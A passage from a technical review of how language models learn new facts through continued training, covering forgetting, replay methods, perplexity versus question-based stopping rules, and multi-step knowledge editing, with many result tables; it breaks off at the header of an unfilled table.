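Here $v_j$ is a weight, $c_j$ is its estimated importance to earlier knowledge, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Such a term can change the end point of training. If the new data alone would move a weight from 0 to 1, an equally strong pull back to 0 makes it settle at 0.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ can trade old knowledge against new. Their stronger claim, that the penalty leaves the end point unchanged, assumes that every token has some entries with importance close to zero. The penalty doesn't hold these entries in place, so they drift to their new values and the old facts are lost.

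They tested the theory on Pythia-160M, a small language model, by training it on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then of 20,000 more. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known weight penalty, slowed the forgetting of the first group but did not change how much the model eventually forgot. Replaying stored biographies preserved more knowledge when the replay set contained one biography of every person than when it contained two biographies of half of them.

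Most developers have no access to the original pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues also had the model generate its own replay text. Their method, STOC, finds the phrases in the new documents that receive the most attention and has the original model continue them. Before the update, the model got the first token of a known person's details right about 95% of the time. After an update with STOC's text as 20% of the training data, it was right 50% of the time, compared with 20% for an older way of generating replay text. When STOC's text made up 10% of the data, accuracy was 22%.

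STOC also helped on real documents. After training on a billion tokens of legal text, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 24% on MMLU questions outside law, about the same as guessing. With STOC, it scored 42%.

### Choosing the text to replay

The theory covers penalties on weights, but the KL penalty acts on the model's predictions, so its effect depends on the text used to compute it. Using old text makes the penalty a form of replay. If it is computed on the update documents, the model remains free to change its predictions on all other text, which may be why the penalty did so little for Padmanabhan and colleagues.

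*InstructReplay* tested this by moving the same penalty from one kind of text to another. Before training, each original model answered 9,600 general instructions covering mathematics, code, translation and other tasks. During the update, half of every batch came from these saved answers. The table gives averages over two subjects and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

| Replayed text | Loss on that text | Gain in new facts | Average decline on five skill tests |
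|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Answers about the new facts | KL | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt | KL | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Next-token | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers to the same instructions | Next-token | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| The model's own answers to the same instructions | KL | 15.5 | 2.4 |

The choice of text mattered far more than the form of the loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a 205-million-parameter model trained first on web text and then on mathematics. Forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, whether the replayed text was real or written by the model, and only slightly higher with the next-token loss on replayed text.

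Replaying a model's own answers takes little compute. In *InstructReplay*, each biomedical update took at most 2.2 GPU-hours, and the saved answers can be reused for later updates. However, the instructions covered the same kinds of task as the skill tests, so the results may be worse for abilities that the replay left out, such as refusing dangerous requests. The new facts also came as question-answer pairs, and short training answers probably caused much of the damage that replay repaired. Nobody has published the obvious next experiment, which is to replay the model's own answers while training on documents, either with plain training or with DiSC.

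### Replay by spaced repetition

Replay usually draws old examples at random. *When to Review*, by Atreya, Batra and colleagues, instead schedules them with SuperMemo-2, an algorithm designed for studying with flashcards. Each time a training example comes up, old or new, the software converts the model's perplexity on it into a score from 0 to 5 and uses that score to schedule its next review. Perplexity below 50 scores 5, and perplexity of 5,000 or more scores 0. An example that scores below 3 returns at the next step. Higher scores lengthen the gap, so an example that always scores 5 returns after 1, 6, 17 and then 50 steps. Old examples make up at most a fifth of each batch.

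The researchers trained TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on changes to Wikipedia articles, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about old and new versions of Wikipedia. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers about old articles, and the last two show Llama-3.2's scores on broader tests.

| Training | TinyLlama, old articles | Llama, old articles | Llama, BBH | Llama, school mathematics (GSM8K) |
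|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 50.2 | 53.9 | 77.6 |
| Plain | 11.7 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Random replay | 25.2 | 46.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Spaced repetition | 49.0 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 76.7 |

The researchers also measured perplexity on TemporalWiki, where the model predicts the last part of a fact, such as a name, from the subject and relation. These facts predate Llama's cutoff, so higher perplexity is a sign of forgetting.

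| Training | Facts that changed between snapshots | Facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,961 | 2,263 |
| Plain | 5,713 | 6,706 |
| Spaced repetition | 2,519 | 3,052 |

Perplexity nearly tripled after plain training and rose by about a third with spaced repetition. The comparison leaves out random replay, so it shows that reviewing old text helps, but not whether the spaced schedule adds to the benefit.

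There are good reasons to doubt that the schedule produced the large gains in the other tests. Under the published settings, one pass over the Wikipedia changes takes about 80 steps and has room for roughly 8,000 of the 31,729 old examples, so most would never come up once, let alone at growing intervals. The marks are also so generous that the schedule would treat easy and hard articles alike. Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of only about 8 on the Playground's invented news, so almost any ordinary article would get a 5.

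The scores look unstable. In a separate set of runs, TinyLlama scored 49.6% on old articles when old examples made up 20% of the training text, but only 23.4% when they made up 35% and 27.4% when they made up 95%. More practice on old articles should not halve the score on them. TinyLlama's 11.7% after plain training is also far below the 25% that guessing gives on four-option questions, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers. The same may be true of Llama, which scored 6.8% in mathematics after random replay. The researchers suggest that random replay can damage reasoning, but they ran each method only once on the broader tests, and random replay helped in *InstructReplay*. Until someone repeats the experiment, random replay of varied text is the better-supported choice.

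### Protecting old facts

A model can keep its skills and still give wrong answers about things it used to know, so its existing knowledge needs separate protection. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts and checked its answers to 21,036 questions before and after. They asked each question ten times, each time with a different set of worked examples, and counted a fact as well known only if the model was right every time.

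The model usually lost more correct answers than it gained. When many of the new facts shared an answer, it tended to give that answer to other questions too. It rarely declined to answer, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts grew.

Mixing in facts that the model already knew worked better than adding paraphrases of the new ones. It produced the fewest losses and the most gains across the 21,036 questions, but it slowed learning. With 3,000 new facts and ten known facts for each, the model learned 48% of the new facts after ten passes, compared with 98% without the known facts. The learning rate was high ($10^{-3}$) and the adapter had the lowest possible rank, so the model might lose less knowledge with gentler training.

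### Why studies disagree about forgetting

Published estimates of the damage vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning lowered general skills by 33.2 points on average, whereas Öncel and colleagues found almost no change. The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Starting model | Update text | Peak learning rate | Change in skills after plain training |
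|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öncel and colleagues | Base | 6 billion tokens of web pages, many of them re-crawled | Tuned for each model | Within 1 point on average, mostly multiple-choice tests |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Post-trained | 5,000 articles that contradict old facts | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | −9 to −16 points in instruction following, mathematics and coding |
| *InstructReplay* | Post-trained | 9,600 short question-answer pairs | $10^{-5}$ | −35 points on tests with written answers, −0.4 on MMLU |
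| *When to Review* (Llama) | Post-trained | Changes to Wikipedia articles | $10^{-4}$ | −39 points in school mathematics, −6 on MMLU |

The measured damage depends heavily on the test. In *InstructReplay*, the same models lost 35 points when they had to write an answer, but almost nothing when the software only compared the probabilities of the options. A study that relied only on multiple-choice tests scored this way would have missed nearly all the damage.

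The starting model also matters, because a base model can't lose what post-training adds. The small losses that Öncel and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the large ones that Padmanabhan and colleagues found.

Learning rate largely determines how much of its existing ability a model loses. After training on the same articles, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 25 points in mathematics at one learning rate and 5 at another. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also found substantial losses in Llama-3.1-8B at higher rates. In its experiments with two Qwen models, settings that harmed one skill tended to harm the others, so a single test that requires written answers can give early warning of damage during tuning.

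The evidence on overlap between the update and the original training text is weaker. Öncel and colleagues did not isolate the effect of re-crawled pages. Padmanabhan and colleagues' two collections allow an indirect comparison. They found that their models forgot less after training on BioASQ than on the Playground, and they attribute this to BioASQ being closer to what the models already knew. But they also used a lower learning rate on BioASQ for three of the four models, which alone could explain the difference. Qwen-2.5-3B, trained at the same rate on both, lost 12.2 points on the three skills after the Playground and 5.3 after BioASQ. BioASQ has about a third fewer documents, so part of that gap may reflect less training.

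Researchers could separate these causes by training the base and post-trained versions of one model on the same documents at several learning rates, with and without old text. Testing every run with both written and multiple-choice answers would let them measure the effect of each factor separately.

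## Deciding when to stop: perplexity against ROUGE

Each further pass over the update documents can teach a model more of the new facts, but it can also make the model lose other knowledge or abilities, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Developers usually go by the training loss, or the perplexity calculated from it, because the training software reports the loss at every step. The loss is a good guide only if a fall in it means that the model is learning facts.

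### How perplexity can fall without new facts

Perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens carry the news. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and only one of them states the new fact. Before training, the model gives that token a probability of 1/1000 and each of the other 99 a probability of 1/4. The perplexity is

$$\exp\left(\frac{99\ln 4 + \ln 1000}{100}\right) \approx 4.23$$

If training raises the probability of the fact to 1/2 and changes nothing else, the model has learned exactly what the developer wanted, but perplexity falls only to 3.97. Other changes can lower it just as much.

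| Result of training | Probability of each ordinary token | Probability of the fact | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.250 | 0.001 | 4.23 |
| Only the fact improves | 0.250 | 0.5 | 3.97 |
| Only the ordinary tokens improve | 0.266 | 0.001 | 3.98 |
| The ordinary tokens improve and the fact gets worse | 0.300 | 0.0001 | 3.61 |

In the last row, perplexity is at its lowest, even though the model is only a tenth as likely to produce the fact as it was before training.

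Li and Goyal looked for a link between perplexity and right answers in the Playground. After training, they compared the perplexity of articles behind questions the model got right with that of articles behind questions it got wrong. They found no clear difference for any method. For Llama with plain CPT, in the test with three distractors, the perplexity was 4.66 for right answers and 4.71 for wrong ones. The articles behind right answers had lower perplexity in all twelve published comparisons, but never by more than 0.11. The dilution would produce gaps this small in articles of about 660 tokens.

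Perplexity was also a poor way to choose between training methods. For Mistral, it was 3.00 after plain CPT and 2.99 after rephrasing, although rephrasing led by 24 points on the distractor questions with the recall step. MCT had both the lowest perplexity, 2.85, and the best score, so perplexity isn't always misleading. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) followed 12 checkpoints of Llama-2-7B through continued pretraining on one subject after another, and also found that perplexity was not a robust measure of what the model had learned about the target subject, artificial intelligence.

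Even near-perfect prediction of the documents doesn't guarantee right answers. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2-7B on 256 Wikipedia articles about films until perplexity reached 1, its minimum. The model then answered 27.6% of questions about the films correctly, compared with 9.5% before training and 72.2% when it had the article in its prompt. They call this the "perplexity curse". Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, found that such models can answer questions about the first sentence of a document but struggle with facts from the middle or end. They attribute this to the model learning to predict each token from all the text before it, which a question doesn't supply.

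Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found that accuracy kept rising as perplexity approached 1, and concluded that learning facts requires minimizing the loss. Their evidence suggests that a developer who wants to add new facts to a model should keep training until the loss stops falling. Mousavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

### Testing after every pass

Mousavi and colleagues chose 50 people and 50 places from the Wikipedia text in Dolma, the public dataset used to train OLMo. Half are common in that text and half are rarer, though even the rarer ones, such as Ed Sheeran and Nagpur, appear in at least 1,000 documents. For each entity, the researchers took its main page and the 99 other pages that mention it most. After removing duplicates, they had 9,171 pages, and they replaced each with its January 2025 version. OLMo had already trained on older versions of these pages,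 so the style was familiar and mainly the facts were new. The researchers meant this to be close to a best case for continued pretraining.

The ten questions about each entity include some on its current state and its links to other entities, and the score is their average ROUGE-1 recall. The researchers trained OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, all in their instruction-following versions, for ten passes with LoRA and tested them after every pass. These are the results of plain training at the even-numbered passes:

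| Pass | OLMo-7B: perplexity | Score | Llama-8B: perplexity | Score | Llama-1B: perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 41 | – | 52 | – | 30 |
| 2 | 8.28 | 45 | 7.16 | 52 | 11.66 | 35 |
| 4 | 8.05 | 41 | 6.54 | 48 | 11.06 | 40 |
| 6 | 7.89 | 39 | 6.12 | 51 | 10.73 | 40 |
| 8 | 7.76 | 38 | 5.80 | 51 | 10.49 | 40 |
| 10 | 7.65 | 35 | 5.56 | 51 | 10.30 | 40 |

Perplexity fell steadily in all three models, but their ROUGE scores followed three different patterns. OLMo improved briefly and ended below its starting point. Llama-8B gained nothing. Llama-1B gained 10 points by the fourth pass and still had them at the tenth. Mousavi and colleagues describe learning as unstable in every model, which fits OLMo much better than Llama-1B. Their broader point holds for all three, since nobody could have told from perplexity which pattern a model was following.

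### Results by training strategy

The researchers also tried four additions to plain LoRA. One put tags around the names of people, places and organizations. Curriculum learning left out documents about entities on which the model already scored at least 60%, and brought them back if the score dropped. The other two each added a KL penalty, one for moving away from the previous pass and one for moving away from the original model. In the table, each cell under a model's name gives the change in score after two passes and after ten. The last column gives the change in general skills after ten passes for OLMo, Llama-8B and Llama-1B, measured as the average of MMLU and SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning.

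| Strategy | OLMo-7B | Llama-8B | Llama-1B | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | +4 / −6 | 0 / −1 | +5 / +10 | −8, −28, −24 |
| Tags around names | +1 / −4 | 0 / −7 | +3 / +3 | −9, −29, −24 |
| Curriculum learning | +2 / −5 | +1 / −5 | +5 / +9 | −9, −15, −19 |
| KL penalty, previous pass | +8 / +1 | 0 / +2 | +5 / +6 | −8, −22, −15 |
| KL penalty, original model | 0 / +2 | 0 / +1 | +1 / +2 | −2, −3, −1 |

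The penalty relative to the previous pass worked best for OLMo and Llama-8B, but it didn't protect general skills. The tags cut OLMo's final perplexity from 7.65 to 4.45, probably because they are easy to predict and pull the average down, but they didn't improve its answers.

Most of the damage to general skills came early. Llama-8B dropped from 72% to 54% in two passes of plain training. Part of this drop may have occurred because the model stopped following the answer format. The prompt required a single letter, and the grading program took the first valid letter in the reply. Llama-1B's score with tagged text was 21% on both tests after six passes, which is below chance and also suggests a format problem.

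The training settings may also have worsened the results. Mousavi and colleagues chose their learning rates because they gave lower perplexity, the measure the paper warns against. The rate was ten times higher for the Llama models than for OLMo, whose skills suffered much less. LoRA also changed only two kinds of matrix, both in the attention layers. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, *Beyond Perplexity* found that adapters in the feed-forward layers retained more facts than adapters of the same size in the attention layers.

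### Common and rare entities

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that a model learns new facts mostly about entities that were already common in its training data. The average scores support this only in part. With plain LoRA, OLMo gained 6 points on common entities and 2 on rarer ones by the second pass. But at its best checkpoint, OLMo gained 7 points on common entities and 9 on rarer ones, and Llama-1B gained 10 and 9 after ten passes of plain training.

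The contrast is much stronger when the researchers count acquired entities, because an entity qualifies only when its score reaches 60%. OLMo started at 49% on common entities and 33% on rarer ones, so a rarer entity could gain 20 points and still count as never learned.

The threshold also makes learning look less stable. With ten questions per entity, one changed answer can move the score by 10 points, enough to turn an acquired entity into a forgotten one. Under plain LoRA, OLMo lost between three and seven entities at each even-numbered pass. Some of these losses must be real, because the average score also fell, but the count alone would be weak evidence of forgetting.

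### A hundred passes, and retrieval for comparison

To find out whether the models needed more training, the researchers trained Llama-1B for 100 passes on only the 100 main pages. The score peaked at 37–38% between the third and fifth passes, then sank to 20–23%, below the original model's 30%. General skills dropped from 50% to below 30% within ten passes and never recovered. Perplexity fell quickly and leveled off. A score below the starting point means that the model could no longer give some answers it could give before the update, or at least not in a form that earned credit on the test.

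Retrieval shows how much of the missing knowledge was in the documents. With the right page in the prompt, Llama-8B scored 67% on common entities and 70% on rarer ones, compared with 63% and 47% at its best trained checkpoint. Training therefore came close to the retrieval score on common entities, which the model already knew a lot about, but fell far short on rarer ones. Even with the page, the model missed nearly a third of the points because of reading errors, strict scoring or both, so a trained model's 54% should be judged against roughly 70% rather than 100%.

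Even when the system had to search all the pages, retrieval matched or beat the best trained checkpoints on average scores. For OLMo, however, training had more entities above 60% than retrieval did (33 against 25), which is another reason to prefer the averages.

Mousavi and colleagues looked for an explanation inside Llama-1B. They estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed when the model named the head of state of one of 16 countries. They call the 50,000 strongest connections a knowledge circuit. After a single pass, most of the original connections had dropped out of the circuit, and its membership kept changing. They suggest that the model repeatedly builds new routes to a fact without strengthening any of them, which would explain why facts come and go. But the analysis covers one small model and one type of question, and it doesn't show that the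 rebuilding causes the forgetting.

### Whether the scoring caused the swings

Word overlap is an imperfect measure of correctness, so some of the rises and falls could come from errors in ROUGE. For short answers, ROUGE is usually accurate enough. In *ListQA*, human graders judged whether 3,313 items from list answers were correct. A ROUGE-1 cutoff of 0.5 matched their labels 89.3% of the time, compared with 92.8% for a language-model judge. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, reports correlations above 0.85 between word-overlap scores and human judgments of correctness on text questions. Jiang and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B under eight conditions with both exact match and ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-L scores were 12 to 19 points higher, but both measures ranked the conditions the same way.

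A constant error would shift every pass equally, so it could not create a rise or a fall. The error could create one only if training changed how the model words its answers. This is plausible here because the models trained on encyclopedia text without their usual chat format, and the software cut every answer off after 25 tokens. A model that had learned to write long introductions might be cut off before it reached the name. Mousavi and colleagues also gave no worked examples in the prompt. *The Illusion of Progress* found that ROUGE and a language-model judge tended to agree more closely when the prompt included five, which encourage a consistent format.

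A change of 1 or 2 points between passes is not worth interpreting, because ordinary noise can account for it. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much benchmark scores vary between neighboring checkpoints of the same run. For models with a billion parameters, scores on the science test ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints.

OLMo's fall from 45% to 35% is too large to come from new wording alone, which would have to hide about 100 right answers out of 1,000. It is less clear that the collapse in the 100-pass run reflects lost knowledge. Jiang and colleagues found that models struggled to keep to a question-and-answer format after several passes over raw documents. When they mixed 64 question-answer pairs into the training text to prevent this, accuracy kept rising. They also used batches of 256 documents, whereas Mousavi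 and colleagues used batches of two sequences, which makes each step noisier. Regrading the answers with a language-model judge and counting the replies that contain no answer would show how much of the collapse is due to format.

Despite these doubts, perplexity is still a poor guide to when to stop training. Llama-8B's perplexity fell from 7.16 to 5.56 while its ROUGE score hardly changed, and scoring errors are unlikely to have hidden a large gain in knowledge.

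### ROUGE-2 as a measure of verbatim recall

ROUGE can also measure how well a model reproduces its training text. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used it to check an early stage of their experiment, in which they trained six base models on 265 articles and short books. They gave each model 150 tokens from a story, had it write the next 100, and compared the result with the original using ROUGE-2.

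| Model | ROUGE-2 before | ROUGE-2 after | Question accuracy before | Question accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.36 | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.49 | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.02 | 0.65 | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.03 | 0.55 | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.02 | 0.66 | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.02 | 0.58 | 29.4% | 30.6% |

All six models learned to reproduce long stretches of the stories, but none became noticeably better at answering questions about them. Later training on other questions about the same stories raised accuracy to between 46% and 59%. The first stage may have stored useful information that the models couldn't yet retrieve, but the later questions could also have taught them about the stories directly.

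Li and Goyal found the same lack of connection with ROUGE-1. For Llama on the Playground articles, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.53 with plain CPT, rephrasing and MCT alike, although with the recall step MCT scored 19 points higher on the distractor questions. Verbatim recall is useful for checking that training has had any effect, but not for deciding whether to continue or stop. If it hasn't risen at all, the learning rate may be too low or the data may contain a mistake.

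### A stopping procedure

A developer can base the decision on questions and control tests instead:

1. Divide the new facts into two groups. Use questions about one group to choose a checkpoint, and save the other group for a single final test.
2. Write similar questions about facts that the update documents don't contain.
3. Test the model after every pass, or after every tenth of a long single-pass run. Include skill tests with written answers, and count replies in the wrong format separately from wrong answers.
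4. Average the scores of neighboring checkpoints.
5. Reject any checkpoint that loses more than a fixed amount of skill, such as 5 points.
6. Stop when the averaged score on the new facts has not improved for three tests in a row. Choose the earliest acceptable checkpoint whose score is about as good as the best.

The final test needs its own facts because the best of several noisy scores partly reflects luck. If chance alone moved each score by a typical 2 points, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look about 3 points better than it is. The questions in step 2 reveal another false gain, in which the model only gets better at taking the test. Atmakuru and Goyal used such a control in their main experiment, which tested whether reinforcement learning makes models memorize false claims from their own reasoning. Recall rose by 4.83 points for claims from rewarded answers, compared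 with 0.17 points for claims from questions outside the training set. They also averaged recall over all later checkpoints, so a brief peak had little effect.

Averaging in step 4 reduces noise, as Heineman and colleagues found for benchmark scores. They also found that scoring benchmarks by perplexity instead of accuracy can make comparisons more reliable. For an update, the equivalent would be the perplexity of the right answer after its question. This avoids most of the dilution because the answer is short and nearly all its tokens carry the fact. Testing a model on the paired true and false continuations in *Beyond Perplexity* also takes little compute. GPT-4o-mini chose the true one 99.56% of the time when it could read the source paragraph, so the items are clear. But a model can assign a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one and still not produce it in an answer,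 so neither measure should replace the written questions.

Mousavi and colleagues' published results show where training would have stopped under different rules. The table covers the even-numbered passes of plain LoRA and the two KL penalties. It leaves out tags and curriculum learning because their perplexities may not have been measured on the same text. Each cell gives the change in the question score, then the change in the average general-skills score.

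| Rule | OLMo-7B | Llama-8B | Llama-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | −6 / −8 | −1 / −28 | +10 / −24 |
| Highest question score | +8 / −4 | +2 / −22 | +10 / −23 |
| Highest question score with at most 5 points of skill lost | +8 / −4 | +1 / −3 | +5 / −5 |

For OLMo, choosing the checkpoint by perplexity would have given a loss of 6 points instead of a gain of 8. For Llama-1B, the checkpoint chosen by perplexity had a large gain in facts, but only the skill limit would have prevented severe damage. A stopping rule based only on questions about the new facts is therefore not enough.

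The stopping point also depends on the learning rate. In Öncel and colleagues' experiments, higher rates made models both gain and lose more answers, and at the highest rates the losses matched or exceeded the gains. They recommend tuning the rate on held-out questions relevant to the application. If every checkpoint fails the skill limit, a lower rate is the first thing to try.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to the end of a shorter one, because the learning rate usually decays during a run. Once the developer knows roughly how many passes work best, it is worth repeating the run with the decay timed to finish there, and then using the reserved questions. Sometimes no checkpoint will justify an update. Llama-8B's best acceptable checkpoint gained one point, whereas searching the same pages raised its score on the rarer entities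 by 11 points without changing any weights.

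## Checking whether the model uses a new fact unprompted

A checkpoint can pass every test described so far and still give outdated advice, because most people who need a new fact don't ask about it. Li and Goyal trained a model on the invented news that the Edinburgh International Science Festival had dropped its private sponsors. When they then asked it which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, the model listed the festival first.

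A model only has to continue from the festival's name to recite the new fact, much as the training articles do. This question requires the model to retrieve the festival as a candidate, account for its change in funding, and leave it out, without any cue about the change.

### Results on the 60 indirect questions

Li and Goyal asked 60 indirect questions, which all ask for lists like this one. They had also fine-tuned the trained models on the 4,200 free-form questions and answers about the updates, and they let the models use the recall step. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with each fact.

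| Model and training | New fact | Old fact | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain CPT | 0.5 | 84.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama, rephrasing | 0.3 | 77.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama, MCT | 0.8 | 83.2 | 16.0 |
| Mistral, plain CPT | 1.1 | 80.2 | 18.7 |
| Mistral, rephrasing | 3.0 | 80.3 | 16.7 |
| Mistral, MCT | 1.8 | 78.5 | 19.7 |
| Search results in the prompt | 16.8 | 66.2 | 17.0 |
| Right passage in the prompt | 69.6 | 25.5 | 4.8 |

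The paper's abstract reports that the best trained models score below 2%, which doesn't match the 3.0% for Mistral with rephrasing. The discrepancy matters little, since 3.0% of 60 questions is about two right answers. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%, so the test can't rank the training methods. It does show that MCT's large lead on direct questions did not carry over. The gap between the trained models and the last row is also far too large to be chance.

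The "new fact" column probably understates how often the models were right. A model that knew about the festival's decision could leave the festival off its list, and that answer would count as "neither". The share of old-fact answers is a better measure of failure, but the paper doesn't report it for the untrained models, so it's hard to tell whether training lowered it.

### Storage, recall or reasoning

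A model could fail these questions because it never stored the new fact, didn't recall it, or couldn't work out what it implied. In the last row of the table, the right passage was in the prompt, so the model didn't need to store or recall anything, but a quarter of its answers still agreed with the old fact. In those cases the model either reasoned badly or relied on its weights instead of the passage. The trained models' answers agreed with the old fact 52 to 59 percentage points more often, and most of this difference must come from failures to store or recall the new fact.

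Li and Goyal tried to rule out a failure to store the new facts by using only updates that both models had identified correctly in the multiple-choice test. This only partly rules it out, because a model may recognize a fact among the options even if it could not produce it unaided. Recall still seems the more likely problem, because in the earlier tests the recall step brought out many new facts that the model had not given in direct answers with the same weights.

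In the recall step, though, a model that writes down what it remembers about Baillie Gifford will probably list the events the company used to sponsor, because the news articles were about the festival. This resembles the reversal curse, since training taught the model to recall the lost sponsors when given the festival, and the question requires the reverse. Search has the same weakness, which would explain why search results helped so much less than giving the model the right passage.

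### Training on background stories and multi-step questions

If recall is the main problem, it should help to train a model on questions that require the new fact as a step towards some other answer. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, do this in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3 model writes a short news report, or background story, about each new fact.
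2. The model that needs the update writes 30 to 60 questions about each fact. If the fact is that the fictional Robert Sterling runs McDonald's, one question asks for the slogan of the company he leads. A filter removes questions that don't depend on the fact.
3. A frozen teacher copy answers each question with the story in its prompt.
4. A student copy learns to match the teacher's predictions, usually without seeing the story. Only its LoRA adapter changes.

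This is context distillation, as in DiSC, except that the student is trained to answer questions instead of predicting sentences from an article. The teacher's response can contain only the final answer or also include the reasoning.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. FictBio has 38 realistic updates, mostly about invented people who take over a government or company. MQuAKE-CF has 341 false facts, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-32B answered correctly when it reasoned first. AlphaEdit is a knowledge-editing method related to ROME and MEMIT.

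| Training | FictBio: direct | FictBio: multi-step | FictBio: two or three new facts | MQuAKE-CF: direct | MQuAKE-CF: multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.5 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 35.5 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 96.5 | 83.5 | 37.5 | 99.3 | 27.1 |
| Distillation, direct questions, answers only | 98.2 | 92.0 | 84.4 | 75.5 | 41.8 |
| Distillation, direct questions, with reasoning | 100 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 99.4 | 60.8 |
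| Distillation, multi-step questions, answers only | 98.2 | 94.4 | 99.0 | 72.3 | 43.6 |
| Distillation, multi-step questions, with reasoning | 100 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 97.9 | 83.0 |

After fine-tuning on MQuAKE-CF, the model could recite almost every new fact but used them in only 27% of multi-step questions. Training on multi-step questions with the teacher's reasoning raised this to 83%. The same procedure with direct questions reached 61%, so 22 points of the gain came from practicing on multi-step questions instead of direct ones.

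The gap between reciting a new fact and using it was smaller for the realistic updates, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.5% on multi-step questions. It did poorly only on questions that combined several updates, such as whether the countries led by two invented presidents share an official language. There are just 32 of these questions, so the lead of 99.0% over 84.4% is about five questions.

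Including the teacher's reasoning helped with the false facts and hurt with the realistic ones. Gao and colleagues attribute this difference to how plausible the updates are. When they trained Qwen on answers alone, its reasoning sometimes recalled a false fact correctly, labeled it "fictional" and went back to the old one. A model can therefore store a new fact and recall it at the right moment but still reject it as untrue. This may also have happened with some of the Playground's stranger updates, though nobody has checked.

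The form of the new information affected this too. When the teacher saw a bare statement instead of a story, its reasoning often included remarks about having to accept the user's claim even if it conflicted with real-world knowledge. A student trained on this reasoning answered only 0.7% of FictBio's multi-step questions correctly, compared with 89.8% after training with stories. With answer-only training and no reasoning at test time, bare statements scored slightly higher than stories on the same questions (95.2% compared with 93.8%), so the paper's description of stories as always beneficial is slightly exaggerated.

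The method moderately reduced accuracy on nearby facts that had not changed, such as a country's currency. Accuracy on these facts fell from 97.0% to 95.4% for FictBio with answer-only training, and from 96.5% to 87.1% for MQuAKE-CF with the teacher's reasoning. The researchers saw no loss on MMLU, but the model occasionally applied an update where it didn't belong. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar. With the method, it scored 95.8% on the questions with several new facts and 78.3% on MQuAKE-CF's multi-step questions, compared with 25.0% and 28.2% with fine-tuning.

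These multi-step questions are easier than Li and Goyal's in one important way. A typical one asks for the head of state of the country to which Toomas Hendrik Ilves belongs. Once the model has identified him as Estonian, all that remains is a direct question about Estonia's head of state. The question about Baillie Gifford never turns into a direct question about the festival. The training questions also closely resembled the test questions, although accuracy held up when the researchers reworded the test. There appears to be no published result for this method on Li and Goyal's 60 questions. The method also requires substantial compute, with Qwen taking between 0.26 and 0.6 GPU-hours per fact to update on these two collections.

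### SYNAPSE and the consequences of invented events

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids implausible facts by inventing future events. Its test collection, ParallelEvents, describes 41 events between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup, a British election and several natural disasters. Most of the facts add to what a model knows instead of contradicting it, which makes them easier to accept than the Playground's. Language models drafted the events, and people corrected about 35% of the entities for consistency.

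The collection has three types of question. Single-hop questions ask for one fact, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Multi-hop questions follow a chain of about three linked facts. Causal questions ask about an effect that the collection doesn't state, such as what an event does to economic activity. An answer to a causal question counts as correct if it names a relevant cause and gets the direction of the effect right.

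The training method, SYNAPSE, has two stages. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes 6 to 15 news articles about each event, and the model trains on them with the next-token loss. In the second, DPO trains the model to prefer answers that reason from the new facts over answers that give an old fact, invent something or needlessly decline. Some pairs reward declining when the model lacks the information to answer. Half of the preference data is general material from the open Tülu 3 collection, included to protect the model's other skills.

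In the main test, Zheng and colleagues inserted 542 facts and asked 1,314 questions. They compared SYNAPSE with IKE, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the facts in the prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: single-hop | Llama: multi-hop | Llama: causal | Olmo-3-7B: single-hop | Olmo: multi-hop | Olmo: causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
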